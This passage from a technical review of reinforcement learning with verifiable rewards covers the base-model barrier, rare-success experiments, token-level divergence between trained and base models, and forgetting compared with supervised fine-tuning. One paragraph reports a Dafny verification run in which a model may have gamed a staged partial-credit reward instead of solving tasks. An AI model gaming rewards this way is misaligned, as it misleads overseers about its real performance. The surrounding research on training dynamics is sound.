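iterations. A correct response that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many iterations, and halving the final error rate doubles them. Drawing up to about 1/α attempts per prompt until one succeeds removes α from the number of iterations, but the number of reward checks still grows with 1/α.

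The average error over all prompts depends on the hardest ones, and Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu use the likelihood quantile to describe this dependence. The quantile at level ε is the success probability that the base model exceeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Suppose a base model has at least a 1% chance of success on 95% of prompts but does no better than random tokens on the rest. Its quantile at ε = 10% is at least 0.01, so training can reach a 10% error rate with a number of checks proportional to 1/0.01, or 100. To reach 4%, the model must learn to solve some of the prompts where it started out guessing at random. With a vocabulary of k tokens and an answer of N tokens, its chance of success on those prompts is 1 in k^N, and the number of checks may grow in proportion to k^N.

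They call this the base-model barrier, and they prove that no method relying only on checks of whole responses can avoid it in the worst case. In a synthetic test with 128-token responses and a vocabulary of 32, there are about 10¹⁹³ possible responses (k^N). The base model's chance of success was below one in a trillion on 4 of the 32 kinds of prompt. They trained it for 4,000 steps with 1,024 attempts in each, about four million in all, far too few to expect even one success on those prompts. Its success rate on them stayed at zero while other prompts improved.

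Rewarding each correct step makes rare solutions easier to find. If a solution has twenty steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it writes a fully correct solution about once in a million attempts. If a checker can verify each step as the model writes it, the model can retry the step until it passes, which takes an average of two tries per step, or 40 for the whole solution. In the general result, the worst-case number of checks grows with N × k instead of k^N. In the synthetic test, step rewards raised the success rate on prompts where it had stayed at zero. The proof assumes a checker that recognises every correct partial response without error, which is hard to build for most reasoning tasks.

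### An experiment with a known starting probability

These theories don't predict how many successes a practical training run needs. This is difficult to measure in an ordinary language model because the probability of a very rare behaviour is hard to estimate. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small world where they could calculate that probability.

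In their text game, obstacles block the exit of a room. Each obstacle has a default tool, such as a key for a locked chest, and an alternative, such as a hammer. In most games, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In the others, the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure gives the same message, "nothing", so a player can't tell whether the key jammed or the rule changed.

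An ideal player would use Bayes' rule. If a share ν of games have the changed rule, the probability that the rule has changed after k failures of the key is

b(k) = ν/(ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2ᵏ).

When ν is 5%, this belief, b, starts at 5% and rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the player has one try left, the key works with probability 0.8 × (1 − b) and the hammer works with probability b, so switching is better once b passes 44%. The best policy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

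Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues generated nine million games with a scripted player that switched with probability b(k) after k failures. They trained language models with 10.7 million parameters from scratch on these games. The models reproduced the player's behaviour almost exactly. For a rule that changes 5% of the time, they chose the hammer with probability 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

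Reinforcement learning shifted these choices further toward whichever tool earned more reward. After one failure of the 5% rule, when the key is still the better choice, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. For a rule that changes 30% of the time, the hammer is the better choice after a single failure, and its probability rose from 67% to 84%. Training did not simply strengthen the habit of using the key, even though the key won most games.

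The outcome was different when the base model rarely switched. The researchers added a second scripted player that kept using the key until it had failed four times. They varied how many games each player contributed, so that the switch after two failures ranged from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They ran GRPO 210 times across seven levels of rarity, with 102,400 attempts in each run and no KL penalty. The model learned to switch on none of the nine tested rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53 runs, and on some of them in the other 19.

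When the switch was most common, 21 of 30 runs took off, meaning the model learned more than half of the rules. None of the 90 runs took off when the switch made up at most one decision in 232. In these runs, training cut the small probability that the base model had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The model rarely tried the hammer, while using the key still won the games where the rule hadn't changed.

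In runs where switching took off, the model also changed behaviour that training had never rewarded directly. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general policy of trying the other tool after the default fails. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that all the rules share one mechanism, so success on any rule makes switching more likely on all of them, but they haven't examined the models' internals to test this. If they are right, the probability of a specific action can greatly understate the chance that the model will learn it, because training can reinforce the general skill through other actions.

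### Counting successful groups

The expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switches and wins was a better predictor of which runs took off than rarity alone. Runs from the same base model often ended differently, so rarity couldn't fully explain the outcomes. If a single attempt at a problem switches and wins with probability q, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. Adding these probabilities over every group in the run gives the expected number. The researchers calculated q from the base model, so this number is available before training starts.

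Across 400 runs, those with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of taking off. About one run in ten took off with 10 expected successful groups, and about nine in ten with 80. Counting successful attempts instead of groups gave worse predictions. For example, 1,024 attempts with a 5% chance of success each give about 47 successful groups when split into groups of 4. Split into groups of 256, they give at most four, even though each group contains about 13 successes. With the most common switch, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

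The count also explains why the rarer switches had seemed impossible to learn. None of the earlier runs had taken off when the switch occurred at one decision in 232. The researchers ran ten more at that rate with four times the budget and ten with eight times. Of these 20 runs, 15 took off, and the count predicted 15.1. The curve's 400 runs include these 20, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a correct forecast of new runs would be. The count also implies that half the runs would take off for a switch ten times rarer if they had about 40 times the original budget, but the researchers did not test this.

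Repeating problems helped, because each repetition makes a new group. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of runs that took off from 1 in 10 to all 10. Another test used a fixed number of groups but drew them from fewer problems. Six of 10 runs took off when the model saw each problem once, and all 10 did when it saw each problem 32 or 64 times. Based on the count, about six should have taken off in every case. The count uses the base model's chance of success, but the model's chance rises as it practises. After 100 steps, it had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times.

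Continuing a run worked better than starting again, because each restart discards whatever progress the model has made towards its first successes. With the whole budget in one run, 9 of 10 runs took off. When the budget was split into eight fresh starts from the base model, at least one start took off in only 3 of 10 cases.

The table shows the count and the minimum divergence for several starting probabilities, assuming groups of 16 attempts and the same probability of success on every problem.

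| Starting probability | Minimum divergence to reach 90% | Groups with a success | Groups needed for 35 successful ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 nats | 81% | 43 |
| 1% | 3.8 nats | 15% | 236 |
| 0.1% | 5.9 nats | 1.6% | About 2,200 |
| One in a million | 12.1 nats | 0.0016% | About 2.2 million |

At a starting probability of 0.1%, 2,200 groups amount to about 35,000 attempts, which is a modest training run. At a starting probability of one in a million, training requires about 35 million attempts, or about 175 billion tokens if each response is 5,000 tokens long.

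The threshold of 35 comes from the key-and-hammer world and shouldn't be used to predict results for other models. It varied even within that world, across 910 runs with thirteen training recipes. Runs with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser needed two to three times as many successful groups, and runs with a strong KL penalty needed about one and a half times as many. Counting groups predicted success better than counting attempts or problems under every recipe, so this pattern seems more robust than the threshold itself. However, the largest model had only 85 million parameters, and the games used an artificial language of 108 tokens. The researchers also tried OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pre-training, but couldn't run the experiment because it won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it wrote invalid moves.

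### Raising the starting probability first

If the main obstacle is the number of attempts, the most direct remedy is to make the behaviour more frequent before reinforcement learning begins. Raising p from 0.1% to 5% would cut the number of groups needed to get 35 successful ones from about 2,200 to 63.

Demonstrations can teach a behaviour the base model almost never shows, because they supply successes the model would rarely find by itself. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a task in which a small transformer must apply a sequence of operations in order. The model can already carry out each operation and only has to learn to combine them. When the reward depends only on the final answer, policy gradient learns short sequences, but beyond a critical length the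 expected update is exponentially small. Supervised fine-tuning learns the longer sequences because it provides the correct result of every step, but someone must already have correct solutions. As Davis and Recht point out, if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no version of policy gradient will make progress.

Easier problems can replace demonstrations. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to find paths through star-shaped graphs. On graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each, it never succeeded in training, either with ordinary reinforcement learning or with any of three methods designed to give better feedback or more varied attempts. Two of the three methods reward intermediate steps, but they score a step by whether it changes the chance of eventually reaching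 the right answer. When every continuation fails, no step appears to change that chance, so all steps score the same.

They then replaced half of the training problems with easier graphs that had five branches of five nodes each, and the same basic algorithm learned to solve the hard graphs. Other easy graphs didn't help. When the easy graphs had only two branches, the model often explored just two branches on the hard graphs too. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. Easier problems therefore helped only when solving them took the skill that the hard ones needed.

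Huang and colleagues also show why training on problems of mixed difficulty can work without a schedule that orders them from easy to hard. The model first learns the easiest problems, which raises its chance of solving slightly harder ones until it begins to solve some of those too. The model improves steadily if the gap between levels is small, but if the gap is large, training stalls for a long time before the model suddenly improves. They observed the same patterns when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

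Ordinary training runs can stall in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a run in which the model earned no reward for 156 steps because the task was too hard, then began to learn once the team gave it an easier starting task. It advises stopping a run if the first few steps produce no groups with both successes and failures. For very rare behaviours, that may be too soon. At a starting probability of 0.1%, a step with 32 groups of 16 attempts contains no success about 60% of the time, so several steps without a success don't show that the model can't learn the behaviour.

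A third approach is to reward partial success. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model, programming puzzles in a language they had invented. The model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000. Training with a reward only for fully correct programs made no progress. They then rewarded the fraction of tests each program passed. Partial scores improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fully correct programs still below 1%. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The one-logit calculation produces a similar curve, in which successes stay rare for most of the training. The partial reward could help where the step-based methods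 on graphs had failed, because a program can pass some tests without passing all of them.

Partial rewards can also reinforce something other than the intended behaviour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a run in which a model wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. The base model's average reward on validation problems was 0.022. With a reward that gave credit in stages, the training reward rose quickly, but later it improved more than performance on held-out problems did. The model could have earned a higher reward by writing more verified programs or by learning to collect partial credit without solving the task, so the researchers had to inspect the programs to tell which.

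## How far do reasoning models move from their base models?

A model trained with RLVR predicts the next token almost exactly as its base model does at most positions, given the same preceding text. The two differ substantially at a small share of positions, and the choices made there account for most of the gain in accuracy. Those choices also change the text that follows, so the models' full responses can look very different. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, tested mainly on mathematics. In most cases, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Models that go through several stages of training may move further.

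### Token-by-token comparisons

In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it. One used DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets each update raise a token's probability by more than standard GRPO does. The other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024. The team then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the trained and base models' next-token distributions at every position in those responses.

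The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The pattern was the same for other models, including Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and for DAPO on graduate-level science questions. In checkpoints from a DAPO run on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the divergence grew much faster during training at the most affected positions than at the rest.

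These percentages depend partly on the top-p cutoff of 0.7 that the team applied before computing the divergence. If both models give the same token more than 70% of the probability, the cutoff removes every other token and the divergence is exactly zero. A rise from 71% to 99% is therefore measured as zero, although it amounts to about 0.30 nats of KL(π‖π_ref) without the cutoff. When the team repeated the measurement without the cutoff, most positions had still hardly changed.

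The average divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end, where a model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied a lot, with large divergences scattered throughout. The word at a position did not reliably predict whether divergence there would be high. For example, "the" was among the most common words at high-divergence positions (those above 0.1), but the models nearly agreed at most places where it appeared.

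Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed far more positions. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The resulting model diverged from the base model throughout its responses, probably in part because it had learned from another model's text. In a separate comparison using the same amount of data and number of steps for both methods, SFT changed the weights about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did for Qwen2.5-32B, and about 7 times as much for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

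### Which tokens become more likely

At high-divergence positions, reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that the base model already ranked near the top. The trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same first choice, and training had changed only the probabilities.

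Training did sometimes make a very unlikely token the most likely one. For DAPO, about 5% of the fine-tuned model's top choices at high-divergence positions had a probability below 1% under the base model, while SimpleRL had almost none. On AIME 2025, text close to what the DAPO model writes contained about 330 high-divergence positions per response, so 5% would be about 16 tokens per response. Each would resemble the earlier case in which "Wait" rose from 1% to 50%.

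Unlikely tokens also matter during training. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a companion paper from the Qwen Pilot Team, describes DAPO runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in which a top-p cutoff prevented the model from sampling improbable tokens. Even a cutoff of 0.95 substantially reduced final accuracy, and stricter cutoffs reduced it further.

### Swapping tokens between the models

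Two models can diverge at a position without any effect on the answer, as in a choice between "so" and "thus". To find out which differences matter, the Qwen Pilot Team generated responses with the base model but sampled some tokens from the trained model. At each position, they computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token predictions given the text so far. If it exceeded a threshold, they sampled the next token from the trained model, and otherwise from the base model. On AIME 2024, the threshold was 0.03 for SimpleRL and 0.08 for DAPO.

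Replacing an average of 38 tokens per response, or about 4%, with tokens from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matches SimpleRL's accuracy. In the reverse test, SimpleRL generated the responses, with tokens taken from the base model wherever the two diverged. Replacing about 5% of the tokens brought accuracy back down to the base model's level. Both tests needed more changes with DAPO, which had gained more from training.

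| Problems | Trained model | Source of the inserted tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens changed per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 8.2% | Over 25% | 38 (3.9%) |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 25.5% | Under 8.3% | 29 (5.0%) |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 8.2% | Over 44% | 280 (7.8%) |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 44.8% | Under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |
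| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 5.3% | Over 14% | 13 (1.5%) |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 12.7% | Under 4% | 31 (4.7%) |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 5% | Over 33% | 230 (6.5%) |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 32% | Under 4.5% | 181 (9.9%) |

The counts exclude switches where the second model supplied the same token the first would have written. In the first row, the program switched models at 75 positions per response but changed only 38 tokens. The team also limited the number of switches, after which the base model finished each response alone. Accuracy rose steadily as the limit increased, so the gain came from many token choices rather than one decisive token.

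Part of this result follows from the design of the test, so the informative part is how few switches were needed. The mixed model matches the trained model exactly wherever the program switches and differs only slightly everywhere else. If the program switches whenever the KL divergence at a position exceeds ε, then by the chain rule the mixed model's total divergence from the trained model is at most ε times the average number of positions where the program doesn't switch. With a low enough ε, the mixed model must therefore perform like the trained one.

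*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The models' first choices differed at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Replacing the base model's choice with the trained model's at all of those positions reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This result was guaranteed, because making every replacement rebuilds the trained model's response token by token.

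In a variation on this experiment, Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's choice of token only where the base model was uncertain, without checking whether the two models disagreed. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. This method changed between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's accuracy for one pair of models, came close for another and gave substantial gains for the other two.

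*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* shows that how many of the base model's tokens must be swapped for the trained model's depends on how the positions are chosen. Across three pairs of models, matching the trained model's accuracy on AIME 2024 required replacing 5% to 30% of tokens. The most efficient rule replaced a token when the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. This required replacing about 10% of tokens. Choosing positions by KL divergence required more replacements, and choosing them by entropy required more still. Replacing tokens at random positions raised accuracy much more slowly.

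Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, replaced tokens using a rule with no threshold. When the two models' most probable tokens differ, the program uses the trained model's. Otherwise it samples from the base model. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training had raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Replacing about 4% of the tokens raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

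### The opening words

Every response that Zhang and colleagues produced by token replacement began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. The base model mostly began in other ways. When they forced the base model to start with "Alright" and then let it continue without help, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from training.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found much larger effects in other models. For each base model, they listed 20 likely two-token openings and, without using an answer key, chose the one after which repeated attempts at a problem agreed most often. Starting Olmo-3-7B's responses with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting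 with "Alright" and a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

Reinforcement learning makes these openings more common. Wang and colleagues trained both models and measured the KL divergence from the base model, in both directions, at each position of the trained models' responses. The divergence peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. The probability of the opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. The lower bound on the divergence needed for these increases is only 0.7 nats for Olmo-3-7B and 1.2 nats for Qwen3-14B.

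Training favoured openings that were already fairly likely. "Okay" without the full stop and blank line works almost as well in Olmo-3-7B, giving 75% accuracy, but it ranked 542nd on average among the base model's possible first tokens, so reinforcement learning would seldom have sampled it.

Several differences could explain why one opening word recovered 35% of the gain in one study and nearly all of it in the other. Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, harder problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, compared with 31,744 for Wang and colleagues. Their trained model may also have learned more that one word couldn't supply. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a result closer to the larger effect in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*. They gave a base model the first 20 tokens written by a model containing only the largest component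 of the weight changes from reinforcement learning. The base model then came close to the fully trained model's accuracy. But 20 tokens are about one sentence, which can convey more than a single word.

The openings work because of associations in the training data. In the late stage of Olmo-3-7B's original training, 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and repeated that stage of training. When they made the new model begin with "Chicken", its accuracy on MATH-500 was 37%, compared with 2% for a model trained on the unedited sample.

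When the researchers supplied "Okay", the edited model could still reason from it and reached 38% accuracy. But the probability that the model would produce "Okay" itself after the full stop and blank line had fallen from 0.15 to about one in two million. Raising that probability to 0.65 would take a KL divergence of at least 8.8 nats at that position, compared with 0.6 before the edit. The model could reason after "Okay" both before and after the edit, so the required divergence reflected how rarely it produced the word, not whether it could reason.

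### Sharpening the base distribution

Reinforcement learning might only sharpen the base model, making its likely responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation with power sampling, which needs no further training. It aims to draw each complete response y with probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)⁴, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Lowering the sampling temperature differs because it sharpens each token's distribution separately, without accounting for how probable the continuations are.

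Power sampling approximates the sharpened distribution by repeated revision, because no program can compute that distribution exactly. It writes a response in 16 blocks and tries ten times to revise the text at each block. Revisions that are more probable under the sharpened distribution are more likely to be kept.

On MATH-500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Across three pairs of models, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and token replacement recovered 87% to 107%. Power sampling did not consistently improve accuracy on AIME. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 9.6%. Greedy decoding, which also favours likely text, scored about as well as power sampling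 or better in both years.

Sharpening helps when a model's most likely responses tend to be correct, which is probably less common on AIME than on MATH-500. RLVR uses the answer check to favour correct responses, whether or not the base model made them likely. The sampler may also have caused some of the failure. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 7% to 13%. The test is therefore stronger evidence against this method, with these settings and this length limit, than against sharpening in general.

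Training narrowed the range of responses, as sharpening would. Across 16 attempts at a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, judged by the first 300 characters, while the trained model produced 3.2. Token replacement kept more of the variety, with 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model no longer had an advantage, solving 61.4% of the problems compared with the base model's 61.6%. Token replacement solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not over the base model.

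Zhang and colleagues also mixed whole responses, taking 92% from the trained model and the rest from the base model. This matched token replacement on single attempts but solved only 61.5% of problems within 256 attempts. Combining the models within each response therefore solved more problems over 256 attempts than alternating between them. These comparisons count attempts rather than computing time, and token replacement runs both models for every token. They also don't establish whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked.

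### Choosing the right token

The positions where training changes a model most are fairly easy to predict from the base model alone. Zhang and colleagues labelled the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence, then trained a classifier to find them from features such as the base model's uncertainty. Given one labelled and one unlabelled position, the classifier ranked the labelled one higher about 97% to 98% of the time.

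The gain depends on which token is used as well as where. When Zhang and colleagues began with "Alright" and then used the base model's most probable token wherever the models disagreed, accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when they used the trained model's token at such positions. Akgül and colleagues similarly found that inserting random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens did no better than leaving its text unchanged.

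Simple rules for imitating the trained model lowered the base model's accuracy. The trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" whenever it was about to start a new section after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The rule interrupted the model at points where its work did not need checking. Combining forced uses of "Wait" with the opening "Alright" reduced accuracy to 0.3%.

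One AIME problem shows how replacing a few of a base model's tokens at the right points can lead it to the correct answer. The problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the solutions fall into two families that share one pair. The base model failed all 16 attempts, while token replacement succeeded in 10. In one successful response, right after the sum 51 + 67 = 118, the base model's most probable next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The models then checked whether the families overlapped, found the shared pair and gave the correct answer of 117. The base model wrote most of that check, and the trained model supplied 84 of the full response's 2,085 tokens.

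Most replacements are ordinary changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, and such changes made up about 75% of the replaced tokens. Only about 2.6% were openings or words of reconsideration such as "Wait". Nobody has worked out which of the ordinary changes affected the answer.

A base model can learn to make good choices without a finished RL-trained model to guide it. Akgül and colleagues trained base models on a few hundred of the models' own attempts. Only where the base model was uncertain, they raised the probability of tokens that led to correct answers and lowered that of tokens that led to wrong ones. On mathematics benchmarks, the results matched or exceeded those of RL-trained models. The method avoids reinforcement learning's repeated rounds of new attempts, but it still needs checked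 answers to learn which tokens to prefer.

### Small differences per token, large differences per response

In the summary of its paper *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team concludes that the trained policy "behaves almost identically to the base policy" except at a few decision points. This is accurate when both models predict the next token after the same text. But the two models usually produce different text, because each changed token becomes part of what the model reads next.

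Replacing a small share of tokens can greatly lengthen a response. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the base model's responses averaged 3,248 tokens and the trained model's averaged 6,504. Replacing 4% of the tokens, with the base model still writing the other 96%, raised the base model's average to 6,217 and made its responses almost twice as likely to be correct. A token-by-token comparison records little change at most of the positions the base model wrote, because it would also have written at length given the same preceding text.

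The divergence over a whole response can also be large when most positions barely change. Suppose two models split their probability between the same two tokens, one 70/30 and the other 30/70. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.082, just above the threshold for DAPO on AIME 2024, and the KL divergence is 0.34 nats. In that test, the program switched models at an average of 410 positions per response. If the models differed by this much at each of those positions, the KL divergence would total about 140 nats. A similar calculation for SimpleRL, with 75 positions and a threshold of 0.03, gives about 10 nats. These are rough illustrations because the measured distributions varied in shape. Much of the total may also come from wording that doesn't affect the answer.

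Cai and colleagues instead measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's text. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The base model's perplexity was about the same on the model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning. It was much higher on responses from models trained by SFT or distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

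Unchanged perplexity doesn't mean zero divergence, however. For text sampled from a trained model π,

ln(perplexity of π_ref) = KL(π‖π_ref) per token + entropy of π per token.

If training concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens, its entropy falls, and the divergence can rise by the same amount without changing the base model's perplexity on its text. For example, a base model with an entropy of 0.3 nats per token has a perplexity of about 1.35 on its own text. If the trained model's entropy is 0.1 and the base model's perplexity on its text is still 1.35, the divergence is 0.2 nats per token, or 1,000 nats over 5,000 tokens. Cai and colleagues used greedy decoding rather than sampling, so the formula doesn't apply directly to their figures. Their result shows that the base model predicts the trained model's responses about as well as its own, but it doesn't show how often the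 base model would have written them.

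## Why does reinforcement learning move a model less than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning tends to move a model less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it trains on responses the model already gives, whereas SFT can use responses the model would almost never write. Shenfeld and colleagues used the name "RL's razor" for reinforcement learning's tendency to favour solutions to a new task that have a small KL divergence from the base model. They also found that models that moved less had less catastrophic forgetting, which is the loss of earlier skills. Later studies dispute how well the divergence predicts forgetting, and whether training on the model's own responses is what prevents it.

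### Reweighting and imitation

Suppose a base model solves a type of equation by factoring in 2% of its responses and with the quadratic formula in 1%. It completes the square once in a million responses, and the rest are wrong. Reinforcement learning will reinforce factoring and the formula, since the model almost never completes the square. The policy nearest to the base model with perfect success keeps the two common methods in their original proportions, at a divergence of 3.5 nats. If a developer instead fine-tunes the model on a textbook that always completes the square, and the model learns to do the same, it must diverge by at least 13.8 nats.

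*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves a similar contrast in a simplified setting, where reinforcement learning amplifies every valid strategy the base model has and SFT reinforces only the demonstrated ones. The effect of SFT therefore depends on how closely the teacher resembles the student. In the paper's experiments, SFT on demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is from a different model family, than in Qwen3-14B-Base.

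Some tokens in the demonstrations seem to cause most of the forgetting in SFT. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) identifies positions where the model assigns high probability to one token but the demonstration contains another. The demonstration's tokens at these positions produce large updates, but such tokens are rare in the model's own responses because the model seldom samples a token to which it assigns low probability. Leaving them out of SFT nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested.

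### The convergence theorem

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the perfect policy nearest to its start. The proof treats training as two alternating steps:

1. Filter: remove the failures from the current policy πₜ, which gives the nearest distribution with perfect success, qₜ.
2. Fit: choose the next policy πₜ₊₁ to minimise KL(qₜ‖π) among the policies the model can represent.

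Repeating these steps leads to the policy with the smallest KL(π‖π_ref) among all representable policies with perfect success. The theorem covers a single choice from a finite list of responses. It also requires the representable policies to form an exponential family, in which training adjusts the weights on a fixed list of features. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge.

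Another condition is that each fitting step must be nearly exact. Ordinary policy gradient takes only a small step towards qₜ before sampling again, which can change the outcome. Consider a version of the equation example that leaves out completing the square and gives each of the three remaining outcomes (factoring, the formula and failure) its own logit. With exact policy-gradient updates, factoring becomes increasingly common relative to the formula because the logit of the more common method grows faster. By the time 99% of responses are correct, about 97% of all responses use factoring and 2% use the formula, compared with 66% and 33% under the nearest policy with the same success rate.

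The divergence is only 3.7 nats, about 0.3 above the minimum, because the method that took over was already the more common one. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove most of a model's variety while keeping it close to the original model in KL divergence.

### Experiments on language models and robots

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use (calling the right software tool). For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to where it started. For SFT, they used the same prompts with responses from stronger models. In mathematics, for example, they sampled up to 16 responses per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the correct answer.

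The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task, in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. Because the learning rate and other settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while the old scores barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also improved it but lowered the old scores, most severely when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. Repeating the SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters gave the same trade-off.

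The pattern also held for OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. Researchers trained it in simulation to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports a related result for robot models that learn several tasks in sequence. The models forgot little with on-policy reinforcement learning and much more when SFT replaced it. However, the method had several components, including on-policy training, and removing any one of them caused severe forgetting.

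### A toy task with many right answers

Training a language model hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small task called ParityMNIST. The network takes an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for an image of a 4. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 digits, each labelled with a random digit of the right parity, and 500 pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how well it still classified clothing.

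Reinforcement learning rewarded any digit of the right parity. SFT used one of two arbitrary sets of labels. The first labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and the second used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. If the base model divides its probability equally among the five correct answers, it already solves the task and doesn't need to move. From there, always answering 0 for even digits requires a divergence of ln 5 (1.61 nats), and dividing the answers equally between 0 and 4 requires 0.92 nats. As in the language models, SFT forgot more than reinforcement learning at the same accuracy.

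They then drew a third set of labels from the perfect policy closest to the base model, which is the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network's accuracy on both tasks. In this setting, the distribution the model learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

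### Separating on-policy sampling from negative examples

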